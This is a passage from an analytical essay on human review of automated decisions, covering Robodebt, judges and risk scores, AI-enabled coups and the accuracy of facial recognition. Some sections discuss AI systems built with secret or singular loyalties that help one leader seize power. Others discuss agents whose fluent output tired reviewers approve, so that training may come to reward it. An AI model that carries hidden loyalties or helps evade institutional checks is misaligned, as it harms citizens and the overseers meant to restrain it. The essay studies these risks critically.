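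The Commission concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. An officer following the old procedure would probably have caught the mistake in the woman's case, because her pay records would have shown she earned nothing while on benefits.

The old review protected people because officers had to find evidence before they claimed a debt. Once DHS dropped that duty, adding people to the new procedure would not have been enough, because they could make the same error as the software. In 2015 DHS ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to claim a debt if the recipient did not respond. A whistleblower later alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that recipients had already supplied.

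Robodebt is weaker evidence against automation in general. Officials chose the rule that caused the averaging error, and DHS could have used the same computers to select files for officers to investigate. In 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

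### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Many governments have responded to cases like this by requiring a human to take part in the decision. Green collected 41 documents that do so, of which 23 were proposed or enacted laws and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned two disputed types of American software, one that predicts reoffending and one that helps child-welfare staff decide which families to investigate. He sorted the documents by what they require:

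- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can avoid the restriction by having an official click to approve each output.
- Fourteen insist that officials keep their discretion, for instance that judges may depart from a risk score.
- Seven want human involvement to be "meaningful". Reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh other information. None of the seven defines the word precisely.

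Green then compares these demands with research, some of it his own, on how people use algorithms, and concludes that most of the evidence is against all three. People often accept wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they usually make the result worse. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm's output did not help people use it better and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. One study found an exception to the general pattern in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their software's errors.

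Green's second objection is that the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt bad software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough. The judge's discretion does not show that it was.

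The research Green cites is strongest when predictions can be checked against outcomes, such as whether a defendant was arrested again. It is less informative about decisions that involve more than prediction. A judge who detains someone with a low risk score may be prejudiced, or may know that the defendant has threatened a witness. Counting overrides does not show which, although harsher treatment of Black defendants with the same score is hard to explain without prejudice. The research also does not measure whether reviewers give people reasons they can contest, or show mercy when they should.

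Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it in important decisions. He would ban some uses, such as face recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would run these experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the algorithm, and would keep monitoring the results. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan, much as the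 city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has to approve new surveillance technology.

This would probably have stopped Robodebt if officials had been honest. The Commission thought a law to permit averaging would certainly have met opposition in Parliament and among the public. But institutions failed in Robodebt as badly as individual reviewers do in Green's studies. Officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. His 2017 report accepted that the system calculated debts accurately, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. When tribunal members ruled against averaged debts, DHS corrected those cases and kept averaging other people's income.

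The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) still recommended institutional remedies, including a clear way to seek review, published business rules and a body to audit automated decisions. It did not recommend that an official approve every automated decision. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Under Green's proposal, an agency's justification could become as much a formality as a reviewer's approval unless outsiders can obtain the real calculations and stop the system.

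### Blame without control

A reviewer who cannot prevent a mistake may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. In a "moral crumple zone", as EPIC summarises her idea, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

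An Observer column on the blog Memex applies the term to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to Air France pilots and to the safety driver in an Uber test car. Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a face recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

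Elish's idea challenges one of the main arguments for review, which is that a person should answer for the result. An agency may want that person there to take the blame for software its leaders chose. Operators can still be at fault, though. The Detroit detectives could have checked where the man was at the time of the crime.

A fair test is whether the person had real control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that control requires a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. An officer who is not allowed to open the file, or who has three seconds for each case, lacks that control. Responsibility then belongs mainly to whoever set those conditions.

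Senior officials were eventually held responsible for Robodebt, but it took years. In March 2026 Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department's officials 11 years earlier, while the original proposal was being prepared.

### How reviewing can wear down reviewers

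Mitchell and colleagues argue that even a good reviewer gets worse at the job by doing it. They build on a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the task and follows what is going on. But the operator still has to take over in the rare, difficult cases that the machine cannot handle.

They think AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, make this worse. An agent can produce plans, searches and file changes faster than anyone can read them, and the user has to approve some of these steps while trying to get a job done. Developers may then train the next version on those approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will favour that kind of output, which is even harder to check.

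This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is early. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on programmers' own reports and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays, and they describe the training loop only as a potential one. The effect may not be equally strong in an official who reviews benefit files or an officer who reviews targets. The paper proposes changes that developers and employers could make to improve human review, and does not recommend giving up on it.

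### What good review would need

Defenders of human review can therefore accept most of the criticism and reply that it describes bad working conditions. They want reviewers to have enough time, independent information and the authority to refuse, and they want someone to audit the results.

Reviewers need more than a minimum number of minutes per case. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving them breaks, rotating them between tasks, and watching for those who get faster while approving just as often. Reviewers also need information besides the machine's answer, such as the pay records that DHS officers used to obtain. They could also record their own view before seeing the machine's recommendation, which Green agrees can help.

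An officer with a target of 200 approvals a day will rarely use a "reject" button, so the button alone does not give the officer authority to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and keep the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval.

Audits can show whether any of this works. An agency could plant 200 known errors among the ordinary cases. If reviewers caught 120 of them, it would know that they catch about 60 percent of such errors, give or take seven percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors but warn that this monitoring is also surveillance of workers, and that reviewers may learn to do well on the measure without reviewing better.

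Green doubts that better conditions will be enough. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and judging a prediction can be harder than making one. He argues that even excellent review would not justify an algorithm that violates people's rights, and might make the algorithm harder to oppose. Careful review also uses the staff time that automation was meant to save, so an agency under pressure to cut its budget will want to shorten reviews.

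To show that human review improves accuracy, its defenders need to know the share of the machine's errors that reviewers catch, *c*, and the share of its correct results that they wrongly overturn, *w*. If the machine's error rate is *e*, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, so review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose the machine is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers catch 60 percent of its errors. If they overturn 2 percent of its correct results, the error rate falls to 3.9 percent. If they overturn 4 percent, it rises to 5.8 percent. With a machine that is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the same reviewers would raise the error rate if they overturned more than about 0.6 percent of its correct results, so a more accurate machine needs reviewers who overturn fewer correct results.

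This calculation treats all errors as equal, which is wrong for airstrikes. Bombing a family by mistake is usually far worse than delaying a lawful attack by an hour, so a reviewer who stopped several valid strikes for each mistaken one might still be worth having. But armed forces would have to show that their reviewers do stop mistaken strikes at the pace they actually work.

Critics who call human review a formality have to show that it fails under good conditions as well as the usual ones. Even then, removing reviewers who catch nothing saves their salaries but leaves all the machine's errors in place. Evidence of rubber-stamping therefore supports full automation only where the machine is accurate enough to act alone and the decision does not require context or mercy.

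## The case that human staff limit what those in command can do

Some critics object to automating surveillance and military decisions even if the machines make no mistakes. They argue that rulers have always depended on police, analysts and soldiers, who cost money and may refuse an order, delay it or leak it, and that the better the machines replacing them are, the fewer people a ruler needs to persuade. For example, a government that wanted to punish peaceful demonstrators would find a face recognition system that named all of them correctly far more useful than one that got half the names wrong.

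Ferguson (2022), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, proposes a way for lawmakers to act on this worry. They would start from the power a technology gives the government, assume that officials will abuse it, and work backwards to the checks needed. He wants those checks to include community institutions with real authority and rights that individuals can enforce. An algorithm could meet Green's requirement that agencies show their software improves decisions and still fail Ferguson's test. Assuming abuse is harsh on honest officials, but a camera network usually stays in use after the officials who bought it have left, and their successors may abuse it.

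### Informers and soldiers

The argument that rulers depend on the people who carry out their orders predates the technology that could replace those people. The philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguished violence, which relies on weapons, from power, which belongs to people acting together. According to the Perpetrator Studies Network (2024), she held that a man without supporters never has enough power to use violence successfully. In a passage reprinted in Amor Mundi's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she writes that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. The one possible exception she saw was robot soldiers, which might let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button.

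Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, repeated a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The date was wrong, since armies still need soldiers more than half a century later, but her claim about what such robots would do to politics does not depend on it. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, applies the same passage to artificial intelligence and drones.

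Arendt's ruler needs informers to find his opponents and armed men to deal with them. If he automates only the informers' work, he has a list of 10,000 organisers but still needs thousands of officers willing to arrest them. If he instead replaces only the armed men, he can clear a square with robots but still needs informers to learn which flats to visit that night. A ruler who automates both jobs needs few willing people for either, so on this argument surveillance and autonomous military units are one problem.

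Parts of this combination already exist. Tokson (2025), in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance*, describes Chinese police robots that scan faces in public places and follow a wanted person until officers arrive. Other robots knock suspects over or fire a net at them. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study of both surveillance and military targeting. Its cases include Sfera, a face recognition payment system in the Moscow Metro that police have used to identify people who took part in earlier anti-government protests. Another case is Lavender, a military system whose users can act on its recommendations without much review. People still make the arrests or decide on the attacks in all these cases, so none is yet an example of a state that can do without willing staff.

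### Tokson's three mechanisms

Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that automated law enforcement pushes governments towards authoritarian rule in three ways.

Automation reduces the number of people a commander has to enlist. Dictators have usually risen by leading a party, an army faction or a political movement, and even a tyrannical local official has to persuade others to follow him. A largely automated police force needs far fewer people, and at the extreme one person could dominate an area with no human allies. Tokson thinks this could happen in a single county as well as a whole country, and points out that powerful local sheriffs in the United States have a long history of corruption.

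Automation also makes the force more obedient. In 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and members barricaded the doors and pushed the soldiers back. When an opposition spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, he pulled it away and pointed it at her. She asked whether he was ashamed of himself, and he backed down. Tokson argues that shame would not have stopped a machine. A robot would have done whatever it was programmed to do when someone grabs its weapon. Tokson does not mention an order to fire, so the episode is evidence of restraint by soldiers who had some choice, not of refusal to obey an order.

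Human employees can also document and report abuses, which Tokson thinks full automation could make impossible. Sometimes the people in charge restrain themselves. Peter Sloly, a former chief of the Ottawa police, says in The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI* that police chiefs voluntarily gave up Clearview AI, a face recognition service. This example gives little support to the argument about staff, because automation would not replace the chiefs and a later chief could reverse the decision.

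Tokson's third mechanism is lower cost, which lets a government watch more people for longer. How much wages have limited surveillance is an empirical question. He also identifies a danger that grows with accuracy. If cameras catch nearly everyone who speeds or jaywalks, the police have legal grounds to arrest almost anybody, so they can single out the government's critics and arrest them for real offences. He cites early evidence that fewer people protest once public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance. This fits his argument, although a government that buys cameras may also be cracking down in other ways.

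### A workforce loyal to one leader

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, extend the argument from the police to the whole state. They note that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace all three with systems that are "singularly loyal", meaning that they obey one person or a small group. A leader with such systems would not need to win supporters before seizing power. Strikes would matter less afterwards, because machines could do the strikers' work. The leader could eventually replace even the allies who had helped.

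They do not expect AI systems to be loyal in this way by default, and they think there would be pressure to make military systems follow the law. They give three reasons why that pressure might fail. Leaders have an interest in obedient systems even if they are not planning a coup. Engineers may find it hard to specify what a machine should do when the law, its orders and ethics conflict, for instance in a constitutional crisis where two authorities each claim to be acting legally. Officials may deploy systems without much scrutiny in a war or another emergency. In one of their scenarios, a country races a rival to build robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settles which takes priority.

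In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 discussion with Filan, Davidson says he thinks the spirit of the US Constitution is clearly against an army of robots that simply obeys the president. But its text was written for human soldiers, and he is not confident that it makes such an army illegal. A president could therefore argue publicly that obedient robots are the normal way for a commander-in-chief to run an army.

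The paper also considers secret loyalties, which someone inside an AI company might build into systems that later run a country's weapons. Davidson told Filan that this would be much harder, because a real force would use hundreds of different systems and human reviewers at the military's contractors might notice a hidden loyalty.

Doing all of this requires AI far beyond what existed when the paper appeared in April 2025, including robots that can fully replace human soldiers. Surveillance alone requires much less, since cameras and software can already do much of the watching. So for some time, a ruler may be able to find opponents with very few people but still need many to coerce them.

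### How many people have to comply

A hypothetical calculation, not based on data, illustrates why the number of people an order needs matters. Suppose an order needs *n* people, each refuses independently with probability *p*, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The probability that everyone complies is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each person refuses 2 percent of the time, an order that needs 100 people goes through about 13 percent of the time, and one that needs five goes through about 90 percent of the time. Five people would block orders as often as the hundred only if each refused about one order in three.

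Real soldiers and officials do not decide independently. Davidson relies on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid fighting one another and end up on the winning side. Each soldier therefore does what he expects the others to do. At the extreme, a group of 100 might always act together and refuse 2 percent of the time. The order would then go through 98 percent of the time, even though each person refuses as often as before. Conformity can also help those who resist if one public refusal convinces everyone else that the order will fail.

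Rulers also choose their staff. If careful selection cut the refusal rate from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the chance that all 100 people comply would be about 82 percent, so in this model selection achieves most of what automation does. Threats lower the refusal rate too, but the people who have to carry them out may also refuse. Automated surveillance of the soldiers would make that refusal less of an obstacle.

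A commander can often replace people who refuse an order. If the replacements refuse at the same rate, he has to ask about 102 people on average to find 100 who will obey. The refusals delay the order and perhaps expose it, but do not stop it.

A leader usually needs active help from only some people, who may be a small part of the whole force. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of a military force were loyal to the leader and the other 90 percent did nothing.

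The calculation fits leaks better than refusals, because a single leak can expose a secret, and replacing the leaker doesn't undo it. If each person has a 2 percent chance of leaking, a secret shared by 100 people gets out about 87 percent of the time, but one shared by five people gets out only about 10 percent of the time. Automation is therefore more clearly dangerous for plans that depend on secrecy than for those a ruler can carry out in the open. For open orders, the effect depends on how often people have refused and whether others followed their example, which can be learned only from the historical record.

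Davidson and colleagues propose preserving this obstacle by spreading control of autonomous weapons among several people. Different officers could each command a small group of weapons, or orders to a large group could require approval from several officials, possibly with a court able to veto them. They also suggest an off-switch that does not rely on the AI's judgement and, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

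These proposals go beyond keeping a human in the loop. A president who personally approved every strike by a robot army would meet that requirement without giving up any power. Even five approvers would stop only about 10 percent of orders if each refused 2 percent of the time, so the approvers would have to be independent of the leader and truly willing to refuse.

### Willing staff, maintainers and logs

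The most serious objection is that dictators have found plenty of people to run their prisons and shoot their opponents. Davidson and colleagues themselves count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in each of them enough soldiers either helped or stood aside. Bernstein, in *Violence*, quotes Arendt's view that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in "massacre and submission" if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But she also admired Denmark's nonviolent resistance to the deportation of Jews, so she did not think resistance was always hopeless under Nazi rule.

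This objection defeats the claim that human staff reliably prevent tyranny, but not the weaker claim that they sometimes prevent it and often make it slower, more expensive or less complete. If the weaker claim is true, automation would remove the most protection where soldiers are likely to refuse orders, as Davidson thinks they would be in the United States. He still considers countries that are already autocratic to be at very large risk, because their leaders have the power to introduce obedient machines despite opposition.

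Machines also need people to build, repair and program them. *The Consequences of Automating and Deskilling the Police* says that automation may lead to police forces being organised very differently, and that some of the new jobs could give their holders considerable influence. An ordinary officer is easier to replace than the only engineer who understands the control software. But a technician who changes batteries may never learn what the robot did the night before, and if he walks out, the robots already charged will keep working. Maintainers therefore limit a ruler less than the same number of soldiers would, unless they can see the orders and disable the machines quickly.

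Defenders of automation can also point out that software keeps records. A camera network can log every search, whereas an officer may lie about why he stopped a driver. The newsletter writer jeffapierson says in *A Liberty Response* that journalists and civil liberties groups have analysed such logs from American camera networks. But he also says that Flock, which runs such networks, has since reduced the detail in its logs, and that a city can answer records requests by saying that the vendor holds the data.

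A log can help a court punish an abuse afterwards, and the prospect of punishment may make officials behave better. But a log does not replace staff who could refuse an order, and it is of little use if the person who gave the order controls the archive or the court. Davidson and colleagues also recommend logging, but want several independent parties to have access to the logs.

### Restraining abusive officers

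Automation might also protect people from the staff. A police chief who bans a dangerous restraint cannot be sure that every officer will obey, whereas robots would apply the ban everywhere at once. Tokson accepts part of this argument and would hold robots to stricter rules than human officers, because the law excuses some force by officers on the grounds that they feel pain, fear, confusion and stress, which robots do not. Under his rules, robots could never use deadly force to defend themselves, and a human operator would direct any deadly force in most cases where a civilian's life was at risk.

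The Cato Institute (2026), an American libertarian think tank, disputes that algorithms make policing fairer by removing discretion. It argues that surveillance software merely replaces human subjectivity with technical failures, such as reading a zero on a number plate as the letter O. Better software could correct that fault, but someone would still decide which plates the police look for. Automation moves discretion from the officer on the street to whoever writes the rules and gives the orders.

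If officers break rules that their chiefs sincerely want to enforce, replacing them with obedient machines will reduce abuse. If the abuse comes from the chief or the president, the machines will carry it out more thoroughly than officers would. Remotely controlled robots could bring some of the benefit without the added danger. They keep officers out of harm's way, as *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) notes, and their operators can still refuse orders.

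A society can also correct abuse by individual officers much more easily than abuse by a leader who commands the whole force through machines. Courts and superiors can remove a violent officer while the rest of the force obeys the law, but they would have nobody to send to remove that leader.

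## Does human review make identification more accurate?

Whether or not human review restrains tyrants, its defenders expect reviewers to catch some of a machine's errors. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in facial recognition.

The tests cover two tasks. In a one-to-one comparison, someone looks at two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. In a one-to-many search, software compares one photograph with a database and returns the closest matches. Live facial recognition, which London's police use in the street, runs a one-to-many search for every passer-by, with a watchlist as the database.

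### Picking a face from a list

Passport offices and police forces often search a large database with a single photograph. Face recognition software returns a "candidate list" of the most similar faces, and an employee decides whether any of them is the right person. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how well people make this decision.

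The researchers used photographs from Australian passport applications. For each one, commercial software searched more than a million passport images and returned the eight most similar faces of other people. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the least similar of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to say whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, point to the right face.

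Students got 45 percent of trials right with adult applicants and 39 percent with children. In a second experiment, which allowed 18 seconds for each list, 48 untrained people averaged 47.6 percent. Twenty-four passport officers who checked such lists daily at work averaged 48.1 percent, so their experience gave them no measurable advantage. Seven specialist examiners did better, averaging 69.1 percent. Length of service made no difference in either group of staff, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

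The reviewer's task is hard partly because the software is good at finding similar faces. When it searches a million faces, it finds strangers who look more like the applicant than anyone a police officer could pick by hand for a line-up. A larger database therefore gives the reviewer wrong matches that are more convincing.

White and colleagues conclude that human error could reduce the whole system's accuracy to half the software's benchmark score. Reviewers might do even worse at work, because people tend to overlook things that rarely appear, and by one estimate only about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. The experiment shows that reviewers make many errors. However, the software did not decide alone in any of the trials, so the results don't show that a passport office would make fewer errors without reviewers.

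### Combining separate judgements

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared people with software working alone. The test used only 20 pairs of photographs, which the researchers had chosen for their difficulty, according to Security Intelligence's *Study reveals benefits of human machine collaboration in face identification*. ID Tech's *Facial Recognition Most Effective When Humans and Machines Put Their Heads Together* reports that 184 people took part, 87 of them trained experts. Four algorithms built between 2015 and 2017 judged the same pairs.

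David White, who worked on both studies, describes the results in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). On average, students misjudged more than 30 percent of the pairs and the professional groups less than 10 percent. Every group included people who did little better than guessing and people who got nearly everything right. The newest algorithm scored above the median forensic examiner. This was a rapid change from an earlier study involving NIST, the US standards institute, which had found trained examiners far more accurate than computers.

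One examiner combined with the best algorithm produced the best result, making no errors on the test and doing better than two examiners combined.

This is the strongest evidence that a person can add accuracy, but it does not involve review in the usual sense. The examiner and the algorithm each rated how likely it was that a pair of images showed the same person, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. If an examiner leans slightly towards "same" for two strangers, but the algorithm rates them as almost certainly different people, the average is correct even though the examiner alone would have been wrong. This works only if the two tend to make different mistakes, which is less likely when the examiner has already seen the algorithm's answer.

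*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison using newer software and an annual proficiency test for forensic staff, again with 20 pairs. On a scale where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect, ten neural networks averaged 87.6 percent, forensic examiners 91.0 percent, and "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural ability to recognise faces, 88.0 percent. The differences between these three groups could be due to chance. Teams in forensic laboratories reached 97.4 percent.

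Novices averaged 76.2 percent. Most were officers of London's Metropolitan Police with no professional experience of comparing faces, so the result is more relevant to policing than one from students alone. When an agency has an ordinary officer check good software, the officer is less accurate than the software they are supposed to correct.

Using examiners instead would be slow. They reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, or about 26 minutes each. Towler and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which examiners who had 30 seconds per pair were more accurate than students, but those who had two seconds were not. An examiner watching a crowd may therefore lose much of the advantage that training gives in a laboratory.

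### Seeing the machine's answer first

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested what happens when people do see an answer before they judge. They analysed responses from 343 volunteers, who compared 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper with no time limit. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so half the labels were wrong.

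When the photographs showed two different people, volunteers who saw no label wrongly called them the same person 19 percent of the time. The label "same person" raised the error rate to 25 percent, and "different people" lowered it to 17 percent. When the photographs showed the same person, volunteers recognised this 70 percent of the time with no label, 72 percent with the label "same person" and 66 percent with "different people".

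Volunteers could still tell faces apart about as well as before, but the label changed how similar two faces had to look before they answered "same person". The label had almost exactly the same effect whether they thought it came from a computer or a human, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's. This suggests that the bias comes from seeing any earlier answer, not from a special trust in machines.

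The labels had a modest effect. Volunteers who had been told that two different people were the same person still rejected the match three times out of four. But they also rejected 28 percent of correct matches, so as reviewers they would discard many of the machine's correct alerts along with most of its false ones. In this experiment, the difficulty of the task caused many more errors than the labels did.

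An officer at work may defer much more than the volunteers, who saw labels that were wrong half the time. Someone who uses a system that is nearly always right has good reason to trust it and less practice at disagreeing with it. Howard and colleagues also warn that people and algorithms may find the same faces confusing, in which case a reviewer will miss the algorithm's errors. They suggest that examiners could judge independently and have a third party combine the results, as in the 2018 study.

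### Evidence from other decisions

Other tasks show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve accuracy where people were better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it where the AI was better. People used to be better than AI at matching faces, but AI is now better than most reviewers.

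Some reviewers may do well even if the average reviewer does not, however. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated that 90 percent of the American judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and 10 percent did better. These estimates depend on statistical assumptions, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But an agency can find its best face reviewers by testing them on faces whose identities are known. White and colleagues recommend this, and it would probably improve accuracy more than requiring years of experience.

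### What the software can do now

The algorithms in these experiments are now outdated. NIST regularly tests commercial face recognition on very large collections of photographs. In its 2014 tests, which White and colleagues cite, leading algorithms put the right person among the top ten matches in 80 to 97 percent of searches. Ten years later, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC failed to identify the right person in 0.15 percent of searches. At the setting used, one in a thousand searches for people not in the database produced a false match.

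In August 2026 the French supplier IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had ranked first in most scenarios of NIST's latest one-to-many evaluation, including every type of mugshot search. This is the company's own account, and a ranking does not show how many errors remain.

These scores depend partly on good photographs. In 2018 NIST found that software using good portraits to search a database of 12 million people had error rates below 0.2 percent. But for at least 10 percent of images, mainly old or poor ones, the software couldn't separate the right match from false ones, and a person had to decide. Newer software has probably reduced that share, but street cameras still capture many faces that are turned away, shaded or half hidden by a hat.

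For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software on video of 401 volunteers who had walked through ordinary crowds during police deployments in 2022. With 18,000 images on the watchlist and a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognised 89 percent of the listed people who passed. It raised a false alert for about one in every 5,700 people who were not listed. The laboratory calculated that a watchlist a tenth of the size would lower that rate to one in 57,000, because each passer-by would have fewer people to be mistaken for.

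### Three million faces in London

The Metropolitan Police set up cameras in busy streets, usually for a few hours at a time, with software that compares every face with a watchlist. When the software raises an alert, officers decide whether to stop the person. *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Metropolitan Police's summary of its own report, covers the year to September 2025. The system scanned 3,147,436 faces that year and raised 2,077 alerts, ten of which were false. That is about three false alerts per million faces and a precision of 99.5 percent.

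Precision was this high because false alerts were very rare and many people on the watchlist walked past, producing about 657 correct alerts per million faces. In a crowd that produced only three correct alerts per million faces, the same software at the same threshold would be wrong in about half of its alerts.

An extreme example comes from some of London's busiest railway stations, where the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The group, which campaigns against the technology, calls the figures laughable. But the Metropolitan Police's false alert rate would also produce about one false alert in 330,000 faces. The lack of correct alerts is more surprising, because the Metropolitan Police's rate would have produced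 more than 200. Either hardly anyone on the railway watchlist passed the cameras, or the software missed them.

Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, had the opposite result. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests and one false alert from 470,000 faces scanned in six months. The other trial also had one false alert, but the Croydon police had chosen a place where they were likely to find people they were looking for.

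These comparisons are rough, because the systems, thresholds and watchlists may all differ. At the one-in-5,700 rate from the National Physical Laboratory's test, scanning 330,000 faces would have produced about 58 false alerts. National police guidance, which the laboratory cites, suggests keeping the rate below one in 1,000 in most operations. A system could meet that guideline and still produce more false alerts than correct ones. At a rate of one in 1,000, the Metropolitan Police would have had about 3,100 false alerts in the year, and only about 40 percent of all alerts would have been correct.

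More recent figures suggest that the low rate was not due to chance. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists each deployment separately. The entries for January to September add up to about 4.39 million faces and 2,688 alerts, of which the force marks 15 as false. It lists just over 40 others as "true" but unconfirmed, and about a dozen appear in no category. Even if all of these alerts were false, about 97 percent of the total would still be correct.

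These figures do not include missed cases. If the force's software missed 11 percent of listed people, as the Corsight product did in the laboratory's test, about 255 listed people would have walked past unnoticed while it made its 2,067 correct alerts. Officers cannot catch these misses by checking alerts.

A correct alert also does not always lead to police action. On 26 March 2026 in Tooting, the cameras raised 15 alerts, all correct, but officers made two arrests and took no action in 12 cases. Officers decide what to do about a correctly identified person separately from checking the identification, and the accuracy figures do not measure that decision.

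### Removing errors and losing matches

Suppose an invented reviewer looks at every alert and rejects 60 percent of the false ones, but also 10 percent of the correct ones. This is a fairly good reviewer, who loses far fewer correct matches than Howard's volunteers did. The effect depends on how many alerts of each kind there are:

| Setting | False alerts | Correct alerts | False alerts removed | Correct alerts lost |
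|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | 10 | 2,067 | 6 | about 207 |
| The same year with one false alert per 1,000 faces | about 3,100 | 2,067 | about 1,900 | about 207 |
| Railway stations | 1 | 0 | 0.6 on average | 0 |

In the London case, the reviewer corrects six errors but introduces 207, making the system less accurate. The same reviewer, with the same skill, can only improve accuracy in the stations, where there are no correct alerts to reject by mistake.

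This count again treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If there are *F* false alerts and *T* correct ones, the reviewer rejects a share *c* of the false alerts and *w* of the correct ones, as before. If acting on a false alert does harm *H* and losing a correct one does harm *L*, review is worthwhile when *F* × *c* × *H* is greater than *T* × *w* × *L*, ignoring the reviewer's wages. With the London figures, review is worthwhile only if acting on a false alert is more than about 34 times as harmful as losing a correct one. With one false alert per 1,000 faces, it is worthwhile as long as losing a correct alert is less than about nine times as harmful as acting on a false one.

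Whether the ratio of 34 is plausible depends on what a false alert leads to and whom a correct one would have found. At that ratio, few people would accept missing rape suspects to spare wrongly flagged people a polite question, but many would accept missing people who were breaking a minor court condition to spare the wrongly flagged a night in a cell.

Raising the threshold is a simpler way to reduce false alerts, though like human review it also misses more true matches. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, there were no false alerts at a threshold of 61. A reviewer who sees only the same two pictures is useful only if they lose fewer true matches than a higher threshold would for the same reduction in false alerts. Phillips and colleagues give some reason to think an expert could do this, and an officer who asks for a name or an identity card has information that the software lacks.

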